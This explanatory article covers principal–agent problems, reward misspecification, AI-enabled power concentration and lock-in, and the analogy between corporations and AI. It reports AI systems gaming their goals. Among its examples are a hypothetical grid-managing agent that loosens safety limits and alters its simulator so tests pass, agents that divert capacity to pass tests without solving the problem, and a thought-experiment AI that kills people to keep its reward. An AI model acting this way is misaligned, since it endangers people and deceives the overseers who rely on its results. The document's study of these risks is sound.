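# Misaligned Incentives of People and Institutions Empowered by Technology, and the Concentration of Power

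## What misaligned incentives, concentrated power and lock-in are

People, companies and governments can often gain by acting against the interests of those they affect. Economists study this as the principal–agent problem. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study the closely related alignment problem, which is how to build systems that pursue the goals people want them to. The two problems combine when an actor with a bad incentive acquires a technology that lets it act faster, on more people and with fewer helpers. Some of the resulting harm is ordinary and already visible. More worryingly, the technology could also shift power to a small group, and that shift could prove impossible to undo.

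### Principals, agents and proxies

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, used to pay its staff partly by how many additional products they sold to existing customers, such as deposit accounts, credit cards, debit cards and online banking. Thousands of employees met their targets by opening accounts without the customers' knowledge. They moved money out of the customers' real accounts to fund the new ones, and the customers often paid fees as a result. The bank's own analysis found more than two million possibly unauthorised accounts, according to *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2016) by the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and two other authorities took a further $85 million.

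An agent acts on behalf of a principal, whose interests the work should serve. The employees were agents and the bank was their principal, though the bank was in turn an agent for its shareholders and, more loosely, for the customers who trusted it with their money. The bank presumably wanted customers to choose to do more business with it, and it used the number of accounts as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that. A proxy works as long as the easiest way to raise it is to do the thing it stands for. Once staff found an easier way, their pay became a misaligned incentive, which is a reward for doing what harms the people one serves or affects. The fees were an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. None of this requires anyone to wish the customers harm, since an employee's desire to keep the job is enough.

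Taking away the agent's freedom would prevent the abuse but also make the agent useless. Korinek and Balwit (2022) explain in *Aligned with Whom?* that a principal delegates because the agent has time, skill or knowledge that the principal lacks, and the agent needs some discretion to use them. That discretion also lets a misaligned agent do damage.

Korinek and Balwit also separate two meanings of "alignment" for an AI system. A system is directly aligned if it serves its operator, and socially aligned if it also serves everyone else it affects. They illustrate the difference with two invented developers. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. The program infers race anyway from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are biased. Ted did not get what he wanted, so direct alignment has failed. Such failures can occur because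 the operator misjudges what to want, because he conveys it badly, or because the system takes the wrong actions even though the goal was conveyed well. Mark builds a social network feed that maximises engagement. Such feeds use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by predicted clicks, replies and viewing time. Mark learns that the feed is making politics much more polarised, and he leaves it running. Social alignment has failed because the feed harms others by doing exactly what he asked.

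Better engineering can help Ted, but it doesn't address the problem Mark poses. A system that followed Mark's wishes more faithfully might only polarise people more efficiently.

### What technology changes

Wells Fargo's staff needed little technology to do what they did, so a bad incentive is enough to cause harm on a large scale. Technology changes how far the harm spreads, how long it continues before anyone stops it, and how many people have to go along with it. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue more generally that the danger of AI lies in familiar human strategies, including coercion, running at a scale and speed that remove the frictions that normally limit them. They don't need to assume that machines have alien goals.

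Reach is the number of people one decision affects. Wells Fargo needed thousands of employees to create two million accounts, whereas an online shop can affect more people through the design of a few pages. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon tricked tens of millions of people into joining Prime, its paid membership, and then made it hard to leave. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case, according to Smith (2025) in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*. The refunds cover sign-ups over six years, and a separate claims process is open to more than 30 million customers, according to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*. Amazon maintains that it has always followed the law, and the settlement is not a finding that the company broke it.

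Technology also extends the reach of individuals. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in July 2025 one criminal used Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation targeted at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies.

Technology can let harm spread faster than institutions correct it. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that began in 2015, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and automatically raised debts from the discrepancies. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 such files a year by hand. By the end of 2016 the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. A Royal Commission later found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, yet it ran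 until mid-2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 930,000 after, so about four in five came after the problems were apparent. (The response comes from the government that replaced the one responsible and is critical of it, but the finding about early 2017 is the Commission's.) The extortionist acted faster still, harming all the victims described in The Japan Times (2025) within about a month, which is less time than many organisations take to notice a theft.

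Korinek and Balwit point out that AI shares speed and reach with other technologies, such as malware and nuclear weapons. In their view, AI systems differ because they increasingly act on their own, which most affects how many willing helpers an actor needs.

Large undertakings normally require many people, and someone has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. These people can stall, leak, resign or refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025) recounts that martial law ended six hours later at the request of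 the National Assembly. Yoon's order could work only if soldiers carried it out. Political scientists use the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power.

In the Robodebt scheme, a government department did without some of the officials it had relied on. According to Information Age, the scheme's designers took people out of the process and aimed to raise as many debts in a week as the department had usually raised in a year. This removed the expense of having an official read the file and contact the recipient, but that official was also the person best placed to notice that the debt was wrong.

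The lone extortionist used software instead of accomplices. Anthropic (2025) described coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, carrying out operations directly on victims' networks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes AI executing or coordinating most of the operations it covers, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. These documents show that one person can now do the work of a gang, but they provide little evidence of how many people do so, because Anthropic can report only the misuse it catches.

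### Power concentration, lock-in and superintelligence

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people can make decisions that bind many, with fewer checks on them. In 2025, three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces, according to an industry survey cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). This market is concentrated, but the companies hold concentrated power only to the extent that customers cannot leave and nobody can overrule the companies on matters that affect everyone else.

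The checks on governments are easier to see. Voters are the principals, and elections let them remove a government that pursues its own goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that governments can also constrain voters by restricting what they do and say, and that AI serving mainly the government makes this easier. The government, which is meant to be the voters' agent, then controls them. Almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours.

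Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. *What is lock-in?* compares several other definitions. Stafforini and Vandermerwe call a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Jess Riedel ties the term to a "singleton", a world with a single decision-maker at the top, whose values never change. The first of these definitions also covers arrangements that last for centuries simply because everyone likes them. The worry about power concerns arrangements that people would change if they could, so reversibility is the better test. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an arrangement is reversible only if people keep real decision rights, have something to replace it with, and have institutions that can revise it. Handing decisions over to machines does not by itself remove any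 of these. Robodebt, for example, was reversible, though slowly, because a court could still end it.

Superintelligence usually means a system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, but politicians have begun to apply the word to much weaker systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a bill that uses it for any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and for any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet the first test while falling well short of the usual definition, and some models of 2026 arguably already do. Whether a given danger "requires superintelligence" therefore depends a good deal on the speaker's definition.

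### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of this subject tend to slide from a bank's sales targets to permanent rule by a few people, as though one were a larger helping of the other. There are at least four claims along the way:

1. Incentives are misaligned now.
2. Technology makes the resulting harm larger.
3. The harm includes a concentration of power.
4. That concentration may become permanent.

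Sienicki and Sienicki insist on a similar separation in arguments about human extinction, where support for one step does not automatically support the whole chain. Suppose someone is certain that incentives are misaligned and gives each of three later claims a one-in-two chance, assuming the claims before it are true. The whole chain then has a one-in-eight chance. Another scandal about sales targets can't raise that figure, because the person is already certain about incentives. It is just as common to make the reverse mistake and doubt an early claim because a later one seems implausible. Finding permanent rule by a few far-fetched is no reason to doubt that Amazon's pages misled people.

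The claims also differ in how capable AI would have to be. Misaligned incentives exist without AI, and modest technology is enough for them to cause larger harm. Robodebt used data-matching, and Prime used web pages. Sienicki and Sienicki note that fairly limited systems can become hard to control once they are widespread enough or connected to important decisions.

AI's role in concentrating power is harder to determine, because dictators have managed without it. What AI adds depends on which human helpers it can replace and who has access to it. 80,000 Hours ranks the danger among the world's most pressing problems, but also lists forces that push the other way, such as strong competition that puts ever better models in ordinary customers' hands. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, could have a similar effect. People disagree about how capable AI would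 need to be to make an outcome permanent. A permanent loss also does not require the third claim to hold. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as economies, states and cultures come to need them less, without a sudden takeover and perhaps without a small group ending up on top.

### Kinds of evidence

An economic model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold at any actual firm. An argument by analogy, such as one that likens companies to AI systems, is only as strong as the resemblance in the respect that matters to the conclusion. Writing out a scenario can show that its steps fit together, but scenarios are weaker than they feel because each added detail makes the story more vivid and less probable.

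Controlled experiments can show that one thing causes another, at least for the people and weeks tested. They are much better suited to testing whether technology enlarges harm than whether it concentrates power, because nobody can randomly assign countries to dictatorship. Statistics cover whole countries and markets and can show how common something is, but they don't separate cause from effect. For example, a government that buys surveillance equipment may become more repressive because of it, or may have bought it because it was already repressive.

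Internal documents and court records come closest to showing that an incentive influenced behavior, because they can reveal what people knew and when. But they usually become public through lawsuits and inquiries, so they over-represent cases that went badly enough to prompt one. Cases like Wells Fargo and Robodebt therefore show that such failures can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

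Nobody can observe that a concentration of power is permanent. Historical evidence shows only how long earlier concentrations lasted and what ended them: the ruler died, a rival grew stronger, or officials or soldiers stopped cooperating. An argument about lock-in therefore has to address whether AI would prevent those endings.

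## Economic models of agents that pursue the wrong goal

Wells Fargo's sales targets look like a badly designed pay scheme. Economists have spent decades working out why it is hard to design a better one, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their answers.

### What a contract can't cover

The principal–agent problem arises when an agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal can't see everything the agent does. She can't trust the agent to act in her interest for a flat salary, and she can't pay for exactly the right actions because she doesn't see them all. She therefore has to pay for something visible, such as sales, which also depend on luck. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), an official summary of contract theory, pay should depend less on performance when the agent's effort is harder to observe.

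Contracts are also incomplete, meaning that they don't specify what should happen in every circumstance. The economist Oliver Hart and his collaborators concluded that an incomplete contract must specify who decides in the cases it doesn't cover. In a private prison, the contractor makes those decisions and keeps the savings. Hart and two colleagues showed in 1997 that this typically gives the contractor too strong an incentive to cut costs at the expense of quality. A US Department of Justice report later found worse conditions in private prisons than in public ones, according to the Nobel Prize summary.

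A further difficulty is that most jobs consist of several tasks, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. The bonus does make teachers work harder at what the test covers. It also draws effort away from curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test doesn't cover. In their model, the best bonus for the tested skill has the same sign as

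B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on tested and untested skills. The fraction is the amount of untested effort that each unit of tested effort displaces, and it depends on how burdensome the teacher finds each kind of effort. Suppose an extra hour of test practice is worth 3 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth 8 an hour. The net value is 3 − 4 = −1, so the school would do better to pay no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

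Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot. If the job is worthless without care, a fixed wage is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that the builder will do a decent amount of work without a bonus. The result helps explain why fixed wages are so common, which simpler models could not easily explain. In fast food, managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no performance pay, while franchisees, who owned the long-term value of their restaurants, kept at least 90 per cent of sales. The result fits this pattern, though other theories could explain it too.

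### Reward functions as contracts

AI designers face a similar problem when they write a reward function, the rule that scores a system's actions. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect points from targets without finishing the race. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that gaps in reward functions are routine and mostly unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Designers can't foresee every situation, trying to do so takes time and money, and they value some things that no known method can teach a system. Sometimes they also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to fill it when they know more.

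The multitask result also applies to AI. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for being considerate to other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest rewarding speed less than the designer could, so that speed doesn't crowd out consideration. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, describe the same distortion in language models: a model trained to be helpful may learn to write long answers because they score well.

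Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict between an AI system and its designer arises as soon as the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, even if the system, unlike a human employee, starts with only the goal its designer gives it. They think the more important difference is that law and custom fill the gaps in a human employee's contract. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot with the same reward and no access to those norms knocks the vase over.

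Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the gaps in evaluation widen as AI systems gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality worth checking, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce at least 55 such qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover at most 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. These percentages count every quality equally, but a developer would presumably check the important ones first. Wang and Huang also call the distortion inevitable, but this follows partly from their assumption that the system gives extra weight to whatever is scored.

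### When an incomplete goal becomes ruinous

In the models so far, leaving something out of a goal does harm, but the harm could be small. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when the harm becomes unlimited. In its model, the state of the world, s, has L attributes, and the human's utility, U(s), rises with each of them. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which combinations are possible, so that more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

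The human can act only through a robot, and she gives it a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step to maximize the proxy. Because the proxy doesn't depend on the omitted attributes, the robot reduces them whenever that frees resources for the others. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

That may be tolerable, if the floor is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large under two conditions:

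- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

Under these conditions, for any level of utility, a low enough floor guarantees that the robot eventually pushes the human's utility below that level. This holds regardless of which attributes the proxy includes and how the robot searches. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the boundedness condition, because each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility than the last for the resources it uses.

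The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The operator uses the first two as the proxy because they are the easiest to measure. Utility rises at first, so an operator who checked the results early would conclude that the proxy was working, but utility then levels off and falls below where it began. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

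One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to limit the robot's effect by making it hold every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But a designer who forgot to mention an attribute will also find it hard to tell the robot to leave that attribute alone.

The other remedy is to update the proxy. At regular intervals, the human looks at the state of the world and tells the robot to pursue the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement if the robot changes the world slowly relative to her reactions and doesn't waste resources. If the robot might waste resources, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. She must also remain able to change the proxy. Combining the two remedies leads, in theory, to the best possible state.

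### An illustration: clicks and accuracy

A hypothetical example shows how capability alone can turn a mild distortion into a severe one. A news feed has ten units of resources to divide between clicks, c, and accuracy, a. Welfare is the sum of their natural logarithms, ln c + ln a. Each extra unit of either adds less welfare than the one before, and welfare falls without limit as either approaches zero. An agent whose pay depends only on clicks pushes accuracy as low as it can.

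| Total resources | Clicks (c) | Accuracy (a) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 100 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 3.91 |

The even split in the top row is the best use of the ten units. In the next three rows, the agent's incentive stays the same and only its ability to crowd out accuracy grows. The damage is slight at first, so experience with a weak agent would be a poor guide to a strong one.

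But technology also creates wealth. In the last row, the total has grown to 100, and welfare is higher than under the even split of ten units, despite the distortion. Since ln c + ln a equals ln(c × a), welfare depends on the product of clicks and accuracy, which must exceed 25 to beat the even split. With 100 units, that requires accuracy above about 0.25. If the agent can push accuracy down to 0.01, the total has to reach about 2,500. Growth therefore outweighs the distortion as long as resources grow by a larger factor than the agent can reduce what its goal omits.

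The answer also depends on whether people can do without the omitted good. If welfare were the sum of square roots instead of logarithms, an even split of ten units would give 4.47, and 100 units of clicks with no accuracy would give 10. Enough clicks would then make up for having no accuracy at all. They could probably also make up for losing many of the other things a feed might neglect, but plausibly no amount of entertainment could replace the ability to remove a bad government.

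Even when growth leaves people better off than before, 3.91 is a poor result for 100 units. Limiting the agent's effect by holding accuracy at 5 would leave 95 for clicks and give 6.16, and an even split would give 7.82. A company can therefore benefit people while wasting much of what its technology makes possible.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses statistics to reach a similar answer. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But selecting for higher scores continues to help if extremely high scores mostly reflect the true goal, and becomes useless and then harmful only if they mostly reflect the measure's errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that in the training of large language models, high scores track real quality early on but stop doing so under stronger optimisation.

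### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a description of the goal full enough to avoid these problems would be impossibly long. They study objectives that score only outcomes, such as a cured disease, not how the agent achieves them. The designer fixes the objective in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

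Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The first is an untrained robot moving at random, which falls over and is useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal, which would rearrange the world into something people never wanted. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes, which an incompetent agent couldn't have made, put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

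Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information about the designer's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ D / p

D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer among those a random goal would produce. The other term, p, is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it aimed for it. A designer who describes only one safe outcome may find that the agent can't reach it, so she needs to list roughly 1/p alternatives.

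Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the values put into the formula. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a random-goal baseline of 0.01, and p equal to one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The alarming conclusion depends on these rough guesses.

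The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, and language models train on vast amounts of human writing, which contains much information about those preferences. The claim that the result covers every objective produced by current industrial methods therefore seems too strong. The argument is more convincing as an account of how competence can make a flawed goal dangerous.

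Marklund and colleagues are fairly optimistic about limiting capability. They prove that even a proxy containing very little information can do better than uninformed behaviour, provided the agent limits how hard it optimises the proxy. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version or stop its training early. But the proof shows only that a suitable limit exists, and a developer would still have to find it. Limits also reduce what the system can achieve, which gives a company with impatient rivals a reason to exceed them. Marklund and colleagues would therefore like agents to keep learning what people want while acting, which resembles updating the proxy.

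### When the system obeys its owner

These models mostly treat the principal as a single person who sets the goal and is harmed by whatever it leaves out. In practice, an AI system's operator often avoids that harm. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the system can then be directly aligned (with its operator) without being socially aligned (with society as a whole).

Suppose that in the illustration the operator earns money from clicks and the readers bear the loss of accuracy. The operator would then prefer to divide ten units into 9.99 of clicks and 0.01 of accuracy. A clumsy system that can't push accuracy below 2 leaves readers better off than one that does exactly what the operator wants, so better direct alignment makes the externality worse. Growth in the total doesn't necessarily help readers. If the total rises to 100 and accuracy is 0.5, the operator has about ten times as many clicks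 as before, but readers have a tenth of the accuracy they would get from an even split of ten units. Looking only at total welfare would hide this loss, because the total rose.

Korinek and Balwit give other examples, including surveillance, manipulation of consumers, and automation that lowers wages. In their account, social alignment requires the balance between harms and benefits that society would choose, not the elimination of every externality. For example, a firm that builds a better product harms its competitors, but society accepts this because consumers gain.

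But people often disagree about what society should choose. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method can combine individual preferences into a complete and consistent social ranking unless one person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a weaker standard and call a system socially misaligned if it contradicts choices on which people broadly agree. They also consider an operator who sincerely tries to serve everyone. If he misjudges what people want, or they change their minds, he becomes a dictator, and without a democratic process nobody can correct him.

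### Correctives, and how concentrated power disables them

The standard remedies for misaligned incentives are liability, taxes, regulation, and competition. Liability makes actors pay for the harm they do by letting victims sue. A tax makes the harmful activity more expensive, and the revenue can compensate the people it affects. Regulation bans some uses of a technology and sets minimum standards for others. Competition lets dissatisfied customers leave.

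Liability, taxes and regulation all require somebody to measure the harm, which may be missing from the proxy because it is hard to measure. If a government taxes a feed's operator for each user complaint about false stories, the operator has a reason to hide the complaint button. The multitask problem then recurs between the government and the operator.

Competition can work without an official measure, but it protects only people who notice the harm and can go elsewhere. Someone whose neighbours believe a false story, for example, can't escape the effects by switching feeds. In economic theory, markets are guaranteed to serve everyone's interests only under strict conditions, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list: people can trade everything they value, including effects on third parties; they share all relevant information; and nobody has market power.

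*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models how far prices can restrain AI agents that divert computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Diversion makes the remaining useful work more valuable at the margin, which discourages further diversion. But it also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, and that risk reduces the reward for useful work more than the reward for the unauthorised task. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. In Pinter's two-sector example, a small tax on AI capacity raises or lowers welfare depending on which sector is taxed. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, which implied low diversion for now, but these guesses are weak evidence about the actual economy.

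Pinter finds that putting many firms' AI under one controller can either reduce or increase diversion. It can reduce diversion because the controller considers losses that separate agents would ignore, and increase it because the controller takes account of the lower wages that result. More generally, an actor that owns everything it damages has good reason to be careful, so the danger is greatest when the harm falls on outsiders who can't make the actor compensate them.

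Each corrective relies on someone independent enough to impose a cost. Liability fails if the defendant can exhaust its opponents or influence the judges. A tax fails if the government is too dependent on the company to collect it. Competition needs a rival, and regulation needs officials who don't answer to the industry they supervise. When the government operates the system, it causes the harm it would normally tax or forbid. This happened with Robodebt, which a court could stop only because the government did not control the court.

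Replacing staff with AI can also weaken social norms as an informal check on organisations. Korinek and Balwit observe that these norms affect companies and governments only through the people who work in them. Employees may refuse to do something shameful even when their contracts allow it, much as a worker walks around a vase without being told to. An organisation that automates their jobs loses that restraint unless its AI systems have learned the same norms and follow them against the operator's wishes, which a perfectly obedient system would not do.

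Concentrated power also undermines updating the proxy as a remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee assumes that the person who can rewrite the goal is also the one harmed by what it omits. If an operator controls the goal while other people bear the losses, even frequent updates may not help them.

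## Are corporations like superintelligent machines?

The agent in these models could be a robot, an employee or a company. Several writers argue that corporations are misaligned artificial agents that already exist. Some add that fear of future machines distracts people from corporations.

### The argument

*An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) starts from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which a large company does. The company's knowledge is stored in databases and in its employees' heads, and its members check an individual's decision against the company's goals before acting on it. The company is also distinct from the people who run it. Apple, for example, fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

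Companies that can't make money disappear, so the survivors tend to be good at gathering and protecting wealth. They have no fixed lifespan, so their wealth can compound for longer, and they can spend it on persuading people to vote in ways that protect them. Kuipers doesn't think this threatens humans with extinction. He compares their possible fate to that of chickens and dairy cows, which are in no danger of dying out. He also thinks people can avoid that fate, since the law already lets a company consider its workers and neighbours if it can show that doing so has long-term value for shareholders.

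Such an agent could look harmless for a long time. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 blog post, describes a thought experiment in which an AI earns reward when people press a button. The AI serves people well until it is powerful enough to kill them and have the button pressed automatically. Companies may have followed a similar course, selling people better products only until they were strong enough to reshape the world to suit themselves. This resembles the news feed example, in which accuracy collapses only once the agent becomes good at its job. But the post offers little evidence that companies have passed such a point, and says its claims need "about a million caveats".

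The novelist Charles Stross (2017) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He compares them with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that turns everything within reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Every company needs revenue, whatever its official purpose, and can sometimes earn more by changing the rules than by improving its product. Stross's main example is the car industry and the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. Road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year.

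Regulation has made cars much safer, but Stross thinks it fails in two ways. Industries can capture their regulators, because the people who understand a complex technology mostly come from the industry that makes it. Regulators can also act too late. By the time the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service, eight years after the company's founding, Uber had spread around the world.

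In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) says that companies lack what psychologists call insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's behaviour is a good idea. Their employees have it, but markets don't reward them for using it. Chiang suspects that technologists who imagine a ruthless superintelligence are really imagining their own companies. He worries more about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence.

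In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) describes how companies use stock options to pay the executives and directors whose job is to restrain the company. These overseers therefore profit from whatever raises the share price, which is also the company's goal, so in AI terms they have the same reward function as the machine they oversee.

Put together, the argument has four premises:

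1. A large company is an artificial agent with goals of its own.
2. Its main working goal is profit, which is only a proxy for what people want.
3. It is more capable than any individual, and it can influence the people whose job is to restrain it.
4. People who fear superintelligent AI fear an artificial agent with the wrong goal, superhuman ability and influence over its overseers.

The argument concludes that what they fear already exists. The second premise is true of many companies, but not necessarily all. Stross himself notes that companies also serve the wishes of whoever is in charge, and Kuipers's reading of the law allows for other aims. The third premise is the weakest, because a company can be "more capable than any individual" in one respect and no better in another.

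### In what sense companies are superhuman

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence combines many minds into a system far more capable than any existing group. Quality superintelligence thinks better, as Einstein thought better than an average physicist.

Of the kinds of superintelligence, companies come closest to the collective kind, according to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety. They can design every part of a smartphone at once, or sell coffee in thousands of places, because people can divide those jobs into pieces that one person can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

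Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the fullest reply to the analogy, makes the same point with games. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft that had to play Go in 2010 could have done little more than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a team of players who cooperated over the internet. According to the article, corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies often seem worse at strategy than their chief executives.

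A simple calculation shows why adding people helps so little with strategy. Suppose each person proposes one idea, the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the company picks the best. The best idea scores about 123 on average with ten people and about 158 with ten thousand. The first ten people raise the best score 23 points above the mean, and the next 9,990 raise it by another 35. This calculation overstates the benefit of adding people, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one.

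Companies are not reliably better than outsiders at prediction. Arbital points out that a company's share price often falls after it does something stupid, so investors can see a mistake that the company did not. Very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. A company also can't do much to improve its employees' minds, and attempts to make the whole organisation think better tend to produce bureaucracy.

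### Why people can usually restrain them

A company acts through people, so other people can generally understand what it does. Governments, rivals, trading partners and the public think as fast as the company does and are at least as clever. They can also pressure individuals inside it. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a company having a rival's chief executive murdered. The company might benefit, but the employees who risked prison would receive only part of the gain, so they would have good reason to refuse.

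Employees also have interests and consciences of their own, so even a tobacco company is unlikely to kill its own staff. But employees offer much weaker protection to outsiders, especially when each contributes only a small part of the harm. Tobacco workers sold cigarettes for decades, and Wells Fargo's staff opened the unauthorised accounts.

By contrast, Arbital's paperclip maximizer can improve its own algorithms, act before people have time to react, and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It might quickly gain a large lead over its nearest rival and invent tactics that no human has thought of. It would also kill everyone who stands in its way. Much of this contrast is true by stipulation, since it compares real, inefficient companies with an imaginary machine that has no inefficiencies. The comparison shows how a superintelligence could be far more dangerous than a company,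 but not that anyone will build one.

### What the analogy can support

Chiang's essay is weakest where it uses the resemblance to dismiss the fear of AI. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepts that companies and future AI systems might both pursue a goal while ignoring everything else people value. But the resemblance is hardly evidence that such AI systems can't exist. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but that doesn't make fusion power impossible. Explaining the fear psychologically doesn't refute it either, because a billionaire who projects his own ruthlessness onto machines might still be right about them.

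The fact that companies have made people much richer without killing everyone is weak evidence that a misaligned superintelligence would do the same, because it would lack the features that make companies controllable. Arbital calls it derailing to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable. That criticism is fair if the speaker is trying to end a discussion of AI, but it isn't a reason to disregard what Chiang says about Google, Facebook and Amazon, since their power doesn't depend on whether superintelligence ever arrives.

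Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that panic about rogue machine minds and utopian hype about AI rest on the same flawed metaphors, which misdirect public concern. Calling a company an AI can similarly draw attention away from the directors who made a particular decision.

The claims that hold up depend only on features companies actually have. An agent doesn't have to be superintelligent to do serious harm while pursuing a proxy. Oversight works badly when the overseers share the reward, whether they supervise a drug company or an AI developer. Stross's point about late regulation applies even more strongly to AI, since a legal process that takes eight years is even less effective against something that changes every few months.

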